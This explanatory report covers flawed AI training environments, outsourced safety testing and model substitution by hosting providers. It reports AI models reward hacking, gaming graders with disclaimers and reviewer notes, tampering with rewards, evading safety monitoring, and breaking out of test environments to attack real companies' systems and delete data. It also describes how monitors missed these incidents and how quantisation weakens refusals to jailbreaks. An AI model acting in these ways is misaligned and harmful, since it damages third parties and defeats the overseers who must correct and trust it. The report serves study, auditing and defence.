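| SWE-Bench Pro, 731 tasks | OpenAI | Broken in any of several ways | 27.4% (AI-assisted review), 34.1% (engineers) |
| Five command-line sets, 1,860 tasks | Zeng and colleagues | Gives full marks for cheating | 22% |
| Agents' Last Exam, 82 tasks | *Veritas* | Accepts a wrong answer or rejects a correct one | 33% |
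| DeepSWE, 106 tasks | *Veritas* | Gives full marks with part of the correct fix missing | 34% |
| MCP-Atlas, 500 tasks | *Veritas* | Gives different verdicts on identical answers | 14% |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the benchmarks. Rajan tested DeepSWE's graders with brief attacks by a single model, rather than by removing pieces of the correct fix, and found hackable graders in only 8% of 112 tasks.

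Dan and colleagues describe how Scale AI and Reflection later revised SWE-Bench Pro, repairing or discarding 480 of its 731 tasks. That 66% overstates how many tasks gave wrong results, because more than half of the repairs changed only grading files or added a fact about the environment, and some of those changes only kept the tests from running too slowly. But 141 tasks had tests that required something the instructions never mentioned.

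Rajan then attacked 100 of the repaired tasks and found 23 that still accepted a wrong solution. One task was to add a security setting that blocks untrusted arguments, and the wrong solution blocked only the two arguments that appeared in the tests. If such faults survive hundreds of hours of paid repair, a developer should expect some in any delivery, even from contractors who did everything they promised. Bought-in tasks may be better than public ones, as Reflection thought, but fewer outsiders can check them for faults.

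### Anthropic's freeze on new environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* is a rare account of these problems inside a large developer. The company published it on 31 August 2026, after its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It reports that by the spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. An automated review examined every environment before and during training, but a person had to decide on each one it flagged, and faults built up faster than staff could deal with them.

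An earlier warning came in February, when Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, began leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software behind them, wrote a specification that every environment and reward had to meet, and asked the people responsible for each environment to test and fix it. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults including hackable graders, broken tasks and wrong settings. It returned these environments to use only after repairs.

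This is not a defect rate for contractors, because Anthropic does not state which environments it bought and which it made, and some of the faults it describes were in its own software. Kourabi and Patel's reporting suggests that some of the environments were bought in, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether those were better or worse than the rest.

Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and the automated review flags 80 of them along with 10% of the 900 good ones. Reviewers see 80 correct flags and 90 false alarms, so they get used to dismissing flags. If they dismiss a quarter of the correct flags, 40 flawed environments stay in training: the 20 that the automated review missed and 20 that it flagged. Anthropic has since begun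 to tighten its rules for dismissing a flag.

### A model trained on 80 hackable environments

To find out what might have happened without these checks, Anthropic trained a model in its Opus class, one of its larger sizes, on 80 of its real environments. It chose environments that a model had exploited during actual training or that reviewers had found hackable.

Anthropic then tested the model in simulated scenarios, some of which drew on recent security incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. Another AI model generated the results of every action, so nothing real was at risk. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated systems belonging to the developer and other companies. It would tamper with its own reward and give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to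 cheat on a task.

Anthropic ran the cybersecurity scenarios on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly as the trained model. The comparison with the earlier version is more informative because the public models differ from the trained one in many other ways. It suggests that practice at fooling graders in ordinary tasks can make a model more likely to do harm in quite different situations.

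An earlier Anthropic study found that models that learned reward hacking on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated that work at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available code and also found some misalignment, as they report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

The experiment is a poor guide to how much harm one bad delivery could do, because all 80 environments were hackable, whereas a contractor's faulty tasks would usually be a small part of a much larger mix. Anthropic also found that training aimed at good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking, so some of the damage may be preventable. But it suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to its released models' behaviour in the security incidents.

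### Whether expensive computing makes buyers pay for quality

The start-up Mechanize has argued that the cost of computing will push developers towards good tasks. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assumed that an attempt at a task would soon use 500,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At $15 per million tokens, Grok 4's public price at the time, one attempt costs $7.50. A group of 64 attempts costs $480, and using the task in five training runs costs $2,400. Saving a few hundred dollars on the task would make little sense if it wasted $2,400 of computing.

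Mechanize sells such tasks, and the article ends with a job advertisement, so the company has an interest in high prices. It predicted that by August 2026, about a year later, developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task. Five months after the prediction, Barber and Denain's interviewees still gave a range of $200 to $2,000. The $15 is also a selling price, and computing costs a developer less if it could not have sold the same capacity to customers.

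The argument works best for faults the developer can see. If all 64 attempts at a broken task score zero, the developer can see this in the training records, drop the task and complain to the contractor. It then loses $480 rather than $2,400, because it won't use the task in the other four runs.

A hackable task can look like a success. The model's score might rise from 5% to 70% as it learns to cheat, which is what a developer hopes to see from a good task. With no reason to suspect wasted computing, the developer may reuse the task and order more from the same contractor. OpenAI has warned that a model's behaviour can look correct in training while the model is pursuing whatever its grader rewards. Tests before release may not reveal the problem either. In a later assessment of its models' conduct, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment as severe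 as the security incidents revealed.

Developers sometimes notice cheating, and responding to it can be very expensive. The three days of training that Anthropic discarded in February must have cost far more than any single task. Such losses give developers a good reason to pay for checks. Paying more per task helps less, because a contractor that receives $2,000 for a task can still spend $200 on it. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the contractor will put its effort into what the developer measures, and a pass rate is much easier to measure than resistance to cheating.

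Faults are easier to trace in environments than in pooled ratings because training scores each task separately. When a model cheats, a developer that keeps good records can trace the cheat to a particular task, and from there to the contractor that supplied it. The developer could hold back part of the payment until it has trained on the tasks and read a sample of the highest-scoring attempts. The contractor would then lose money for a loose grader even if the task had passed every earlier check.

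## Outsourced safety testing and the internet-access incidents of 2026

Developers do much of their safety testing themselves, but they also hire outside firms, which build simulated workplaces much like the ones used in training. Developers use a model's scores in these simulations to assess its safety instead of to train it. In 2026, a fault in one firm's tests allowed models from four developers to get into real organisations' systems.

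### What outside testers build and run

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that outside testers offer more varied scenarios than the company could build alone and an independent view of its models. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian report based on CNBC's coverage, names Irregular, METR and Apollo Research among the few testers with the necessary skills. Irregular, a Tel Aviv start-up founded in 2023, has about 35 employees.

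Many of Irregular's tests are capture-the-flag exercises. Irregular invents a company, simulates its network and hides secret information, the "flag", on one of the machines. The model has to break in and retrieve it. Developers usually switch off some of the public version's safeguards to measure what the model can do without them, so the test is safe only if the model cannot reach any real systems.

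Irregular works for the developers whose models it tests. METR is a nonprofit funded by donations, but it still depends on developers to let it use their models free of charge.

### How long testers get

A typical turnaround is about 48 to 72 hours, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. In that time the firm usually runs at least thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one older model for comparison.

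Irregular can run many simulations at once, but people cannot read them that quickly. Spending five minutes on each of 3,000 runs would take 250 hours. A single run can also take up much of the schedule. The runs that went wrong in Anthropic's tests lasted 10 to 34 hours, and a 34-hour run leaves only 14 to 38 hours for setup, checking the results and writing the report.

Irregular does not say who sets these deadlines, but the developer decides when to hand over the model and when to release it. Until recently, outsiders often tested the final version shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A serious finding at that point could delay the launch. Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and it has an interest in the argument because it hopes to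 do such work itself.

When the deadline is fixed, any extra check of the environment takes time away from the tests that the developer is paying for.

### Who controls the findings

A lenient safety tester may please its customer, the developer, because much of the harm from a missed danger falls on the public. The developer therefore has less reason to inspect the tester's work than to inspect a labelling firm's, since careless labelling harms the developer itself. A tester that wants more orders or continued access also has a reason to be lenient.

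The public evidence concerns developers' control over what testers publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. But two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

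On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out what Anthropic expects of evaluators, including that they hold no shares in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Only evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic can require redactions from those in the upper two tiers, but they may dispute the redactions in public. METR is in the top tier, and six of its staff have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

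Reports by evaluators with more access can contain more redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but they had relied solely on the company's internal risk report. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw much more, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check them against the redacted evidence.

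OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on one of its security incidents, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises Reuters' reporting. The researchers said the report's main conclusions stayed the same. None of these cases proves that an evaluator changed a finding to keep a customer.

### Closed tests with an open connection

The incident in that OpenAI report also led to the discovery of the fault in Irregular's tests. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases and stopped all such testing.

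Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which a model had entered real organisations' systems, all during tests in Irregular's environments. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, although it could not immediately reach one of them. It published its account on 30 July.

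The review had missed some runs because Anthropic had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts. Staff discovered the gap in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of tests unrelated to security. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported on 9 September that the search had found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

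| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, took user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database |
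| Internal research model | 1 | Entered a company's systems, then stopped when it concluded that they were real |

In the Opus 4.7 case, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic considered this the most serious harm of the three incidents it disclosed in July.

### What each side assumed

Anthropic wrote the prompt, including the statement about internet access, and Irregular built the machines, which were connected to the internet. Anthropic evidently believed that the environment was closed, but it is less clear what Irregular believed.

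In its July account, Anthropic attributes the open connection both to a "misunderstanding" between the companies and to a "misconfiguration" that neither knew about. These are different faults. If Irregular thought Anthropic wanted the connection, the specification was unclear. If both wanted a closed environment, Irregular delivered something other than what they had agreed, though perhaps by accident. Irregular says the access was unintentional, but also that some realistic tests need controlled internet access. It plans to record each test's set-up and assumptions more clearly with its customers. The written order would help show which fault occurred, but neither company has published it.

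No public evidence shows that Irregular left the connection open or skipped a check to save money or time. Leaving the connection open wouldn't obviously save money. Skipping a check would save a little time, and short deadlines make that a plausible motive.

### The missing check

Before the first run, either company could have tried to reach a public website from inside the environment. If the machines had the same settings as in later runs, the attempt would have succeeded and exposed the fault. Anthropic acknowledged that careful checks of every route to the internet would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

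Irregular normally checks that a fictional company's name does not belong to a real one, but in this case its check missed a little-known website. A better search might have prevented the attack by Opus 4.7, but it would not have prevented the other two incidents disclosed in July, in which the models reached organisations unconnected to the fictional company's name.

Finding the fault later was much harder. Six of the 141,006 runs led to the three incidents, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of them, and a 95% chance would have required sampling about 55,000 runs. Testing the connection is easier because the fault is present whether or not a model exploits it.

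### Why nobody noticed for six months

These tests instruct models to carry out attacks, so the logs are full of them, and a reviewer would have had to notice that one target among many was real. Irregular says that existing monitoring tools also flag most of a model's legitimate actions, and that the incidents usually began hundreds of steps into a run.

Anthropic was also watching these tests less closely than its other work. In its post of 31 August, it admitted that its security efforts in the spring had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some risky tests live, but it generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had relied largely on the environment's settings to contain models. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not detected the intrusions either.

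A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also went wrong that summer, but AISI detected the problem much faster. It had deliberately given the models internet access. The test began on 25 July, and three days later AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. AISI contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI (2026), whose model was responsible for two of the 19 unauthorised actions. The comparison suggests that monitoring network traffic can reveal problems that reviewing a sample of transcripts misses, although AISI's incident may have been easier to spot.

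Anthropic started its search only after OpenAI's announcement. Before 21 July, a full review would have been expensive and would probably have seemed unlikely to find anything. OpenAI's case gave Anthropic a specific danger to look for and showed what could happen if it was missed. The two faults were quite different, however. OpenAI's models had escaped a closed environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw, while Irregular's environment was already open.

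Irregular was in a better position to find a fault that affected several customers, but it learned of this one from Anthropic.

### The same supplier at four developers

Soon after learning of the problem, Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had reached the internet in the same way. One model had mistaken a real website for the fictional target, broken into it and used login details it found.

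Meta's case became public on 5 August. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and that Irregular called it the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed. According to Antena 3, Meta had learned of the problem from Irregular.

Google's case became public in September. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, likewise attributes it to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* identifies the partner as Irregular and dates the incident to May. Google said its model had entered three companies' systems by guessing or finding login details, and stopped each time.

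The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a supply-chain problem rather than separate failures of the models. The common supplier explains why four competitors had the same fault. A developer that hires the same tester as a rival also gets no independent check on that tester's environments.

### Irregular's own account

Irregular published its findings after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had made their own disclosures. It focused on the test with the overlapping name and attributed the whole issue to "a single evaluation scenario". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario.

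Irregular said incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, but gave no total. Critics pointed out in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that it also gave no dates. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, noted that Irregular offered three explanations for the overlapping name: human oversight, the obscurity of the real website, and the chance that somebody registers a matching address after the test is designed. Irregular proposed checking names again before each run, among other remedies, but this directly addresses only the third explanation. Woodward also complained more broadly that an outsider could not test any of Irregular's statements.

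Some of the vagueness may come from Irregular's customers, since a contractor can't easily describe incidents that a customer has not disclosed. Irregular said it waited to publish its account until all the relevant customers had commented publicly. Irregular had already notified the affected developers in late July, but Google's case was still not public when the account came out.

METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* pointed out that METR's November report on Anthropic, which dealt with the speed of AI research, was separate from this investigation. The detailed accounts of the Irregular case still come from the companies involved.

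### How much the models contributed

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (whether models behave as their developer intends). It argued that the models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the simulation. Anthropic was encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

By 9 September Anthropic had changed its view and found two faults in the models themselves: they tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they recklessly pursued the task even when that could do harm. It regretted making strong claims about what the models believed based only on their written reasoning.

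The change came partly from experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points during the incidents and altered what they saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more willing to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it was allowed to attack. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

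The newest model may have stopped by chance, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns. This is also a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from Google's statement that its model stopped.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic found no single cause in Mythos 5's training, though it suspects faulty training environments contributed to the incidents.

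The open connection was still a fault despite these findings, and Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly closed environment. But the supplier is not solely to blame, since a more cautious model could have found the connection and done no harm.

### What Anthropic now asks of its partners

On 31 August, Anthropic published rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. It had asked them all to commit to these rules, and it resumed outside tests on that basis. It also follows the rules in its own tests.

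- **Isolation.** By default, the environment has no internet access and connects only to the model itself. Someone must verify this before every evaluation. The partner should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second closed environment.
- **Solvable tasks.** The partner confirms that each task has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its target tends to look elsewhere. Opus 4.7 and the internal research model both turned to real systems after failing to reach their fictional targets.
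- **Scope.** The prompt lists permitted targets and actions and phrases limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains a valid instruction even if somebody leaves a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor that knows the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

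Several of these rules would have helped in the Irregular case, but live monitoring may be less reliable than it sounds. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But another type, which reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

The rules also turn a vague expectation of safety into a specification that a developer can check, but they leave most of the checking to the partner and do not provide for an audit by Anthropic. A partner with 48 hours to deliver could falsely report that it had verified the isolation, and the results would look the same. Anthropic could test the connection itself in a few minutes before each evaluation. The supervised escape attempts are meant to be carried out at length, so a developer that wants them done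 properly has to hand over the model earlier or accept later results.

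## Whether a hosting provider serves the model that was ordered

Even a well-run safety test covers only the version of a model that the tester used. Developers often let other companies run their models for users, and also rent other firms' models for their own work. In both cases, the customer sends text to a hosting provider and gets text back without seeing which model wrote it. In model substitution, the host answers some or all requests with a different or cheaper model than the one it advertises.

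### How a host saves money

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which must be held in the memory of expensive chips while the model runs. Quantisation stores these numbers at lower precision. The original weights usually use 16 bits each. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of sixteen values and is about a quarter of the size (Kaya, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, 2026). A host can also compress the model's working memory, the KV cache, which grows with the length of the conversation.

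Using a smaller or older model can save more. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give the example of a host that sells the 405-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 but runs the 70-billion-weight version. A host can also do this for only some requests. Suppose a million tokens cost it $2 with the ordered model and $0.50 with a smaller one. If it sends 10% of requests to the smaller model and the rest to the ordered one, it saves 15 cents per million tokens, or $15,000 on an order of 100 billion.

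A host can also process less text. It might drop the beginning of a long conversation, cut answers short, or limit how much the model reasons before it answers.

A host can serve a model at low precision without deviating from the specification. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, built its model Kimi K2 Thinking to run at 4 bits, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking*, so a host that serves it at 4 bits is following the specification. If an order names a model but no precision, an 8-bit copy may also meet the order.

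### Why it matters during development

Developers use rented models to grade answers and to write training data. If a host sends a tenth of the grading requests to a smaller model, a tenth of the scores come from a grader the developer never checked. If that grader is easier to fool, a few cheating attempts will pass, and training reinforces cheats most strongly when they are rare. If the smaller model writes example answers, the developer's model learns to imitate its mistakes.

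A safety tester who rents a model may also get the wrong one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sent the same disguised harmful requests to official services and to three unofficial resellers. With one disguise, answers from Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while those the resellers sold under that name scored about 0.67. A tester who relied on a reseller would have underestimated the danger. With GPT-5 mini and a different disguise, a tester could have overestimated it, because one reseller's answers scored 0.04 and OpenAI's scored 0.02.

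### What compression does to refusals

A compressed model can keep its general quality and still lose much of its safety training. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 compressed versions of six small models. In ten of them, quality was fully or nearly preserved, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the ten came from two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Another 4-bit format and formats with about five to eight bits per weight changed the refusal rate by less than three points.

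Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 4-bit copies. Llama 3.2 complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. However, the 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 was less safe than the original in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer. The share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2% when an AI judge labeled them, and rose more when humans did. The third model showed no significant change.

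To find out why, Kaya added random errors to the weights, the same size as the rounding errors. On average these changed behaviour very little, whereas reversing the real rounding errors reversed the effect. The outcome therefore depended on how each weight was rounded, and the number of bits predicted it poorly. A developer that wants to know whether a 4-bit copy still refuses has to test that particular copy.

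Compressing a model's working memory leaves its weights unchanged, so a developer that checked only the weights would find nothing wrong. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this compression on eleven models with up to 72 billion weights. One 8-bit setting in vLLM, open-source software for running models, made a Qwen model comply with 30.3% of the requests it had refused. Another 8-bit setting did so for 7.1%. With a 4-bit working memory, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. Google's Gemma 2 stayed safe down to 3 bits, but its safety collapsed at 2 bits.

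All these models are far smaller than the leading ones. Larger models may stay safer at low precision, since a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model was safe at 4 bits, but the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model still lost nearly all its refusals at 2 bits.

### Evidence from gateways and resellers

Gateways sell access to many developers' models through one account. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ten commercial gateways. The researchers put 55 questions to official services and trained classifiers to recognise each model by features such as whether its answers were correct and how many reasoning steps it used. They then put the same questions to the gateways.

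For GPT-5, the classifier recognised 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own service. Of the nine gateways that offered the model, five scored 89% or more, and the others scored 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%. A gateway that adds its own instructions to each request could lower its score without switching models, though that seems an unlikely explanation for a score of 13%.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether gateways shortened long conversations. They gave GPT-4o an identity and a preference, changed the preference midway, and asked about both at the end of 25 turns. OpenAI's service passed the check at turn 24 in all five trials, while one gateway passed it once. That gateway may have dropped the early messages or used a weaker model. Eight of the ten gateways billed GPT-4o correctly, but one charged 63% more than its own prices and token counts implied.

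Zhang and colleagues studied resellers that operate without the developers' permission, often for customers in countries where the official services are unavailable. The researchers found 17 of them, whose services appeared in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models at each of three resellers. Of these 24 offerings, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its answers to selected questions. In a trial with known models, the test wrongly flagged 3% of services that were running the advertised model, so error alone would produce, on average, fewer than one failure in 24.

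At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of the two charged OpenAI's full price. This substitution looks like a way to save money. But two of the 11 failures pointed to a larger model than the one ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller is unlikely to make that swap to cut costs, so these may be errors in the test or in the reseller's routing. Zhang and colleagues stress that a mismatch does not establish intent.

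Passing the fingerprint test didn't guarantee normal service. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, yet there it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% at Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning. Higher prices did not predict better accuracy.

These results are a poor guide to how large cloud companies behave. Fifteen of the 17 resellers were run by individuals without a verifiable identity, and four have closed, so these resellers had little reputation to lose.

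### Faulty set-ups that look like substitution

Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many companies host them. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) announced a public comparison of these hosts because performance varied between them. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the check replays a fixed set of prompts at each host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. It mainly tests tool calls, which are outputs requesting the use of another program, such as a search engine.

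Moonshot reports in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that it ran further tests and found "widespread" differences between hosts. Moonshot competes with these hosts and recommends its own service, so it benefits from showing that they do worse. But it doesn't accuse them of cheating. It traced many of the complaints it received to wrong settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

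vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how large an innocent difference can be. An engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM and sent it Moonshot's test of about 4,000 requests. Moonshot's service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls, and the engineer's copy produced 218. The weights were the right ones, but the software had three faults:

- It left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often carried on the conversation as plain text instead of making a tool call.
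- It turned empty messages into a piece of computer code, which then appeared in the prompt.
- It threw away valid tool calls whose labels were in a slightly different format.

After Moonshot changed the model's prompt template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Some of the remaining errors occurred because vLLM lacked a component of Moonshot's own service that stops the model from calling tools the user hasn't offered. A host can therefore serve the published weights honestly and still perform worse than the official service.

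None of these faults saved anyone money. A simple fault would usually affect all similar requests and be fixed once somebody reported it. Substitution is more likely if the wrong answers appear only for some customers, or never on well-known test questions. Even then, an overloaded host might have rerouted requests to keep its service running.

### Tests that use only the answers

Asking a model what it is reveals little. Cai and colleagues found that models' answers often identified the correct model family but almost never the correct size or precision. A host can also add a hidden instruction telling one model to identify itself as another.

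A classifier trained on many answers can do better when the models differ a lot. In earlier work, classifiers distinguished unrelated models about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same family about 80% of the time. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell each of four models from its 8-bit copy, using 10,000 answers from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance.

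Standard benchmarks can also fail to reveal a substituted model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. A host that keeps its sampling temperature secret can blame a low score on that setting.

#### Comparing two sets of answers

An auditor with trusted answers from the claimed model can compare them with the host's answers to the same prompts. One measure is the maximum mean discrepancy:

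MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the host, y and y′ are two trusted answers, and E means the average. The function k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The auditor adds the average number of matches within each set and subtracts twice the average number between the sets.

Suppose each answer is 50 tokens long. Two answers from the host match at 12 positions on average, as do two trusted answers, but an answer from the host and a trusted one match at only 9. The difference between the two sets is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the average match between them would also be 12 and the difference would be 0, apart from chance. To allow for chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and flags the host if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a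 difference as large as the original one.

Cai and colleagues measured the test's power, or how often it flags a host that deviated. For smaller models, the power stayed below 0.2 even when every answer came from an 8-bit copy. The test did better on 70-billion-weight models, but when only 20% of answers came from the copy, its power fell to about 0.05, the rate at which it would flag an honest host. The test can also raise false alarms, because the same model gives somewhat different answers on different software.

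### Tests that use the model's weights

An auditor who has the weights can run the claimed model and measure how well the host's answers fit that model. This works for open models such as Kimi. For a closed model, only its developer and the companies it trusts with the weights can run this test.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, proposed a test that needs one answer from the host for each prompt:

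1. Generate many answers to the same prompt with a trusted copy of the model.
2. Score every answer, including the host's. At each token, the trusted copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the rank of the token that appears in the answer.
3. Find where the host's answer falls among the trusted ones: r = (number of lower scores + U × number of equal scores) / number of trusted answers. U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.
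4. Repeat this for n prompts and check whether the values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the models are the same.

The check for evenness sorts the values and compares each with the position it would have if they were perfectly spaced:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Here rᵢ is the i-th smallest value, and a large total means an uneven spread. For example, if the host's answers usually contain less likely tokens than the trusted answers do, most values of r will be close to 1. Zhu and colleagues found that the test detected a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 more reliably than maximum mean discrepancy did.

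But the test depends on the auditor knowing the host's settings. An honest host that uses a higher temperature also produces less likely tokens, so the test may flag it.

#### API-TAIL

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tried to separate such harmless settings from substitution. A different temperature shifts all the answers together, whereas a host that uses another model for a tenth of requests adds a few answers that look odd at any temperature. The test has four steps:

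1. Score how surprising each answer is to the claimed model. At each token, s is the actual surprise (the negative logarithm of the token's probability), H is the surprise the model would expect on average, and σ² is its variance. The answer's score is z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ².
2. Find the single temperature, between 0.30 and 1.80, at which the scores of all the answers add up to as near zero as possible.
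3. Count the answers that still score above 3.
4. Flag the host if the count exceeds a threshold. To set it, the auditor runs the model under 16 to 19 honest configurations, with different temperatures, hidden instructions and penalties for repetition. For each one, the auditor finds a count that at most 5% of simulated audits exceed, then uses the highest of these counts.

If the scores followed a normal distribution, fewer than one answer in 200 would score above 3 by chance. The thresholds were higher, at five to eight such answers, to allow for the settings honest hosts use. With a threshold of seven and 10% substitution, about eight of the 20 substituted answers have to score above 3 before the test flags the host.

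Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 services that appeared honest from their documentation and a short check. The false-alarm rate, how often the test flags an honest host, was at most 0.069 on every service. To measure power, they mixed real answers from other models into answers from the claimed one. The table shows the power with 200 requests and 10% of the answers substituted.

| Model ordered | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
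|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
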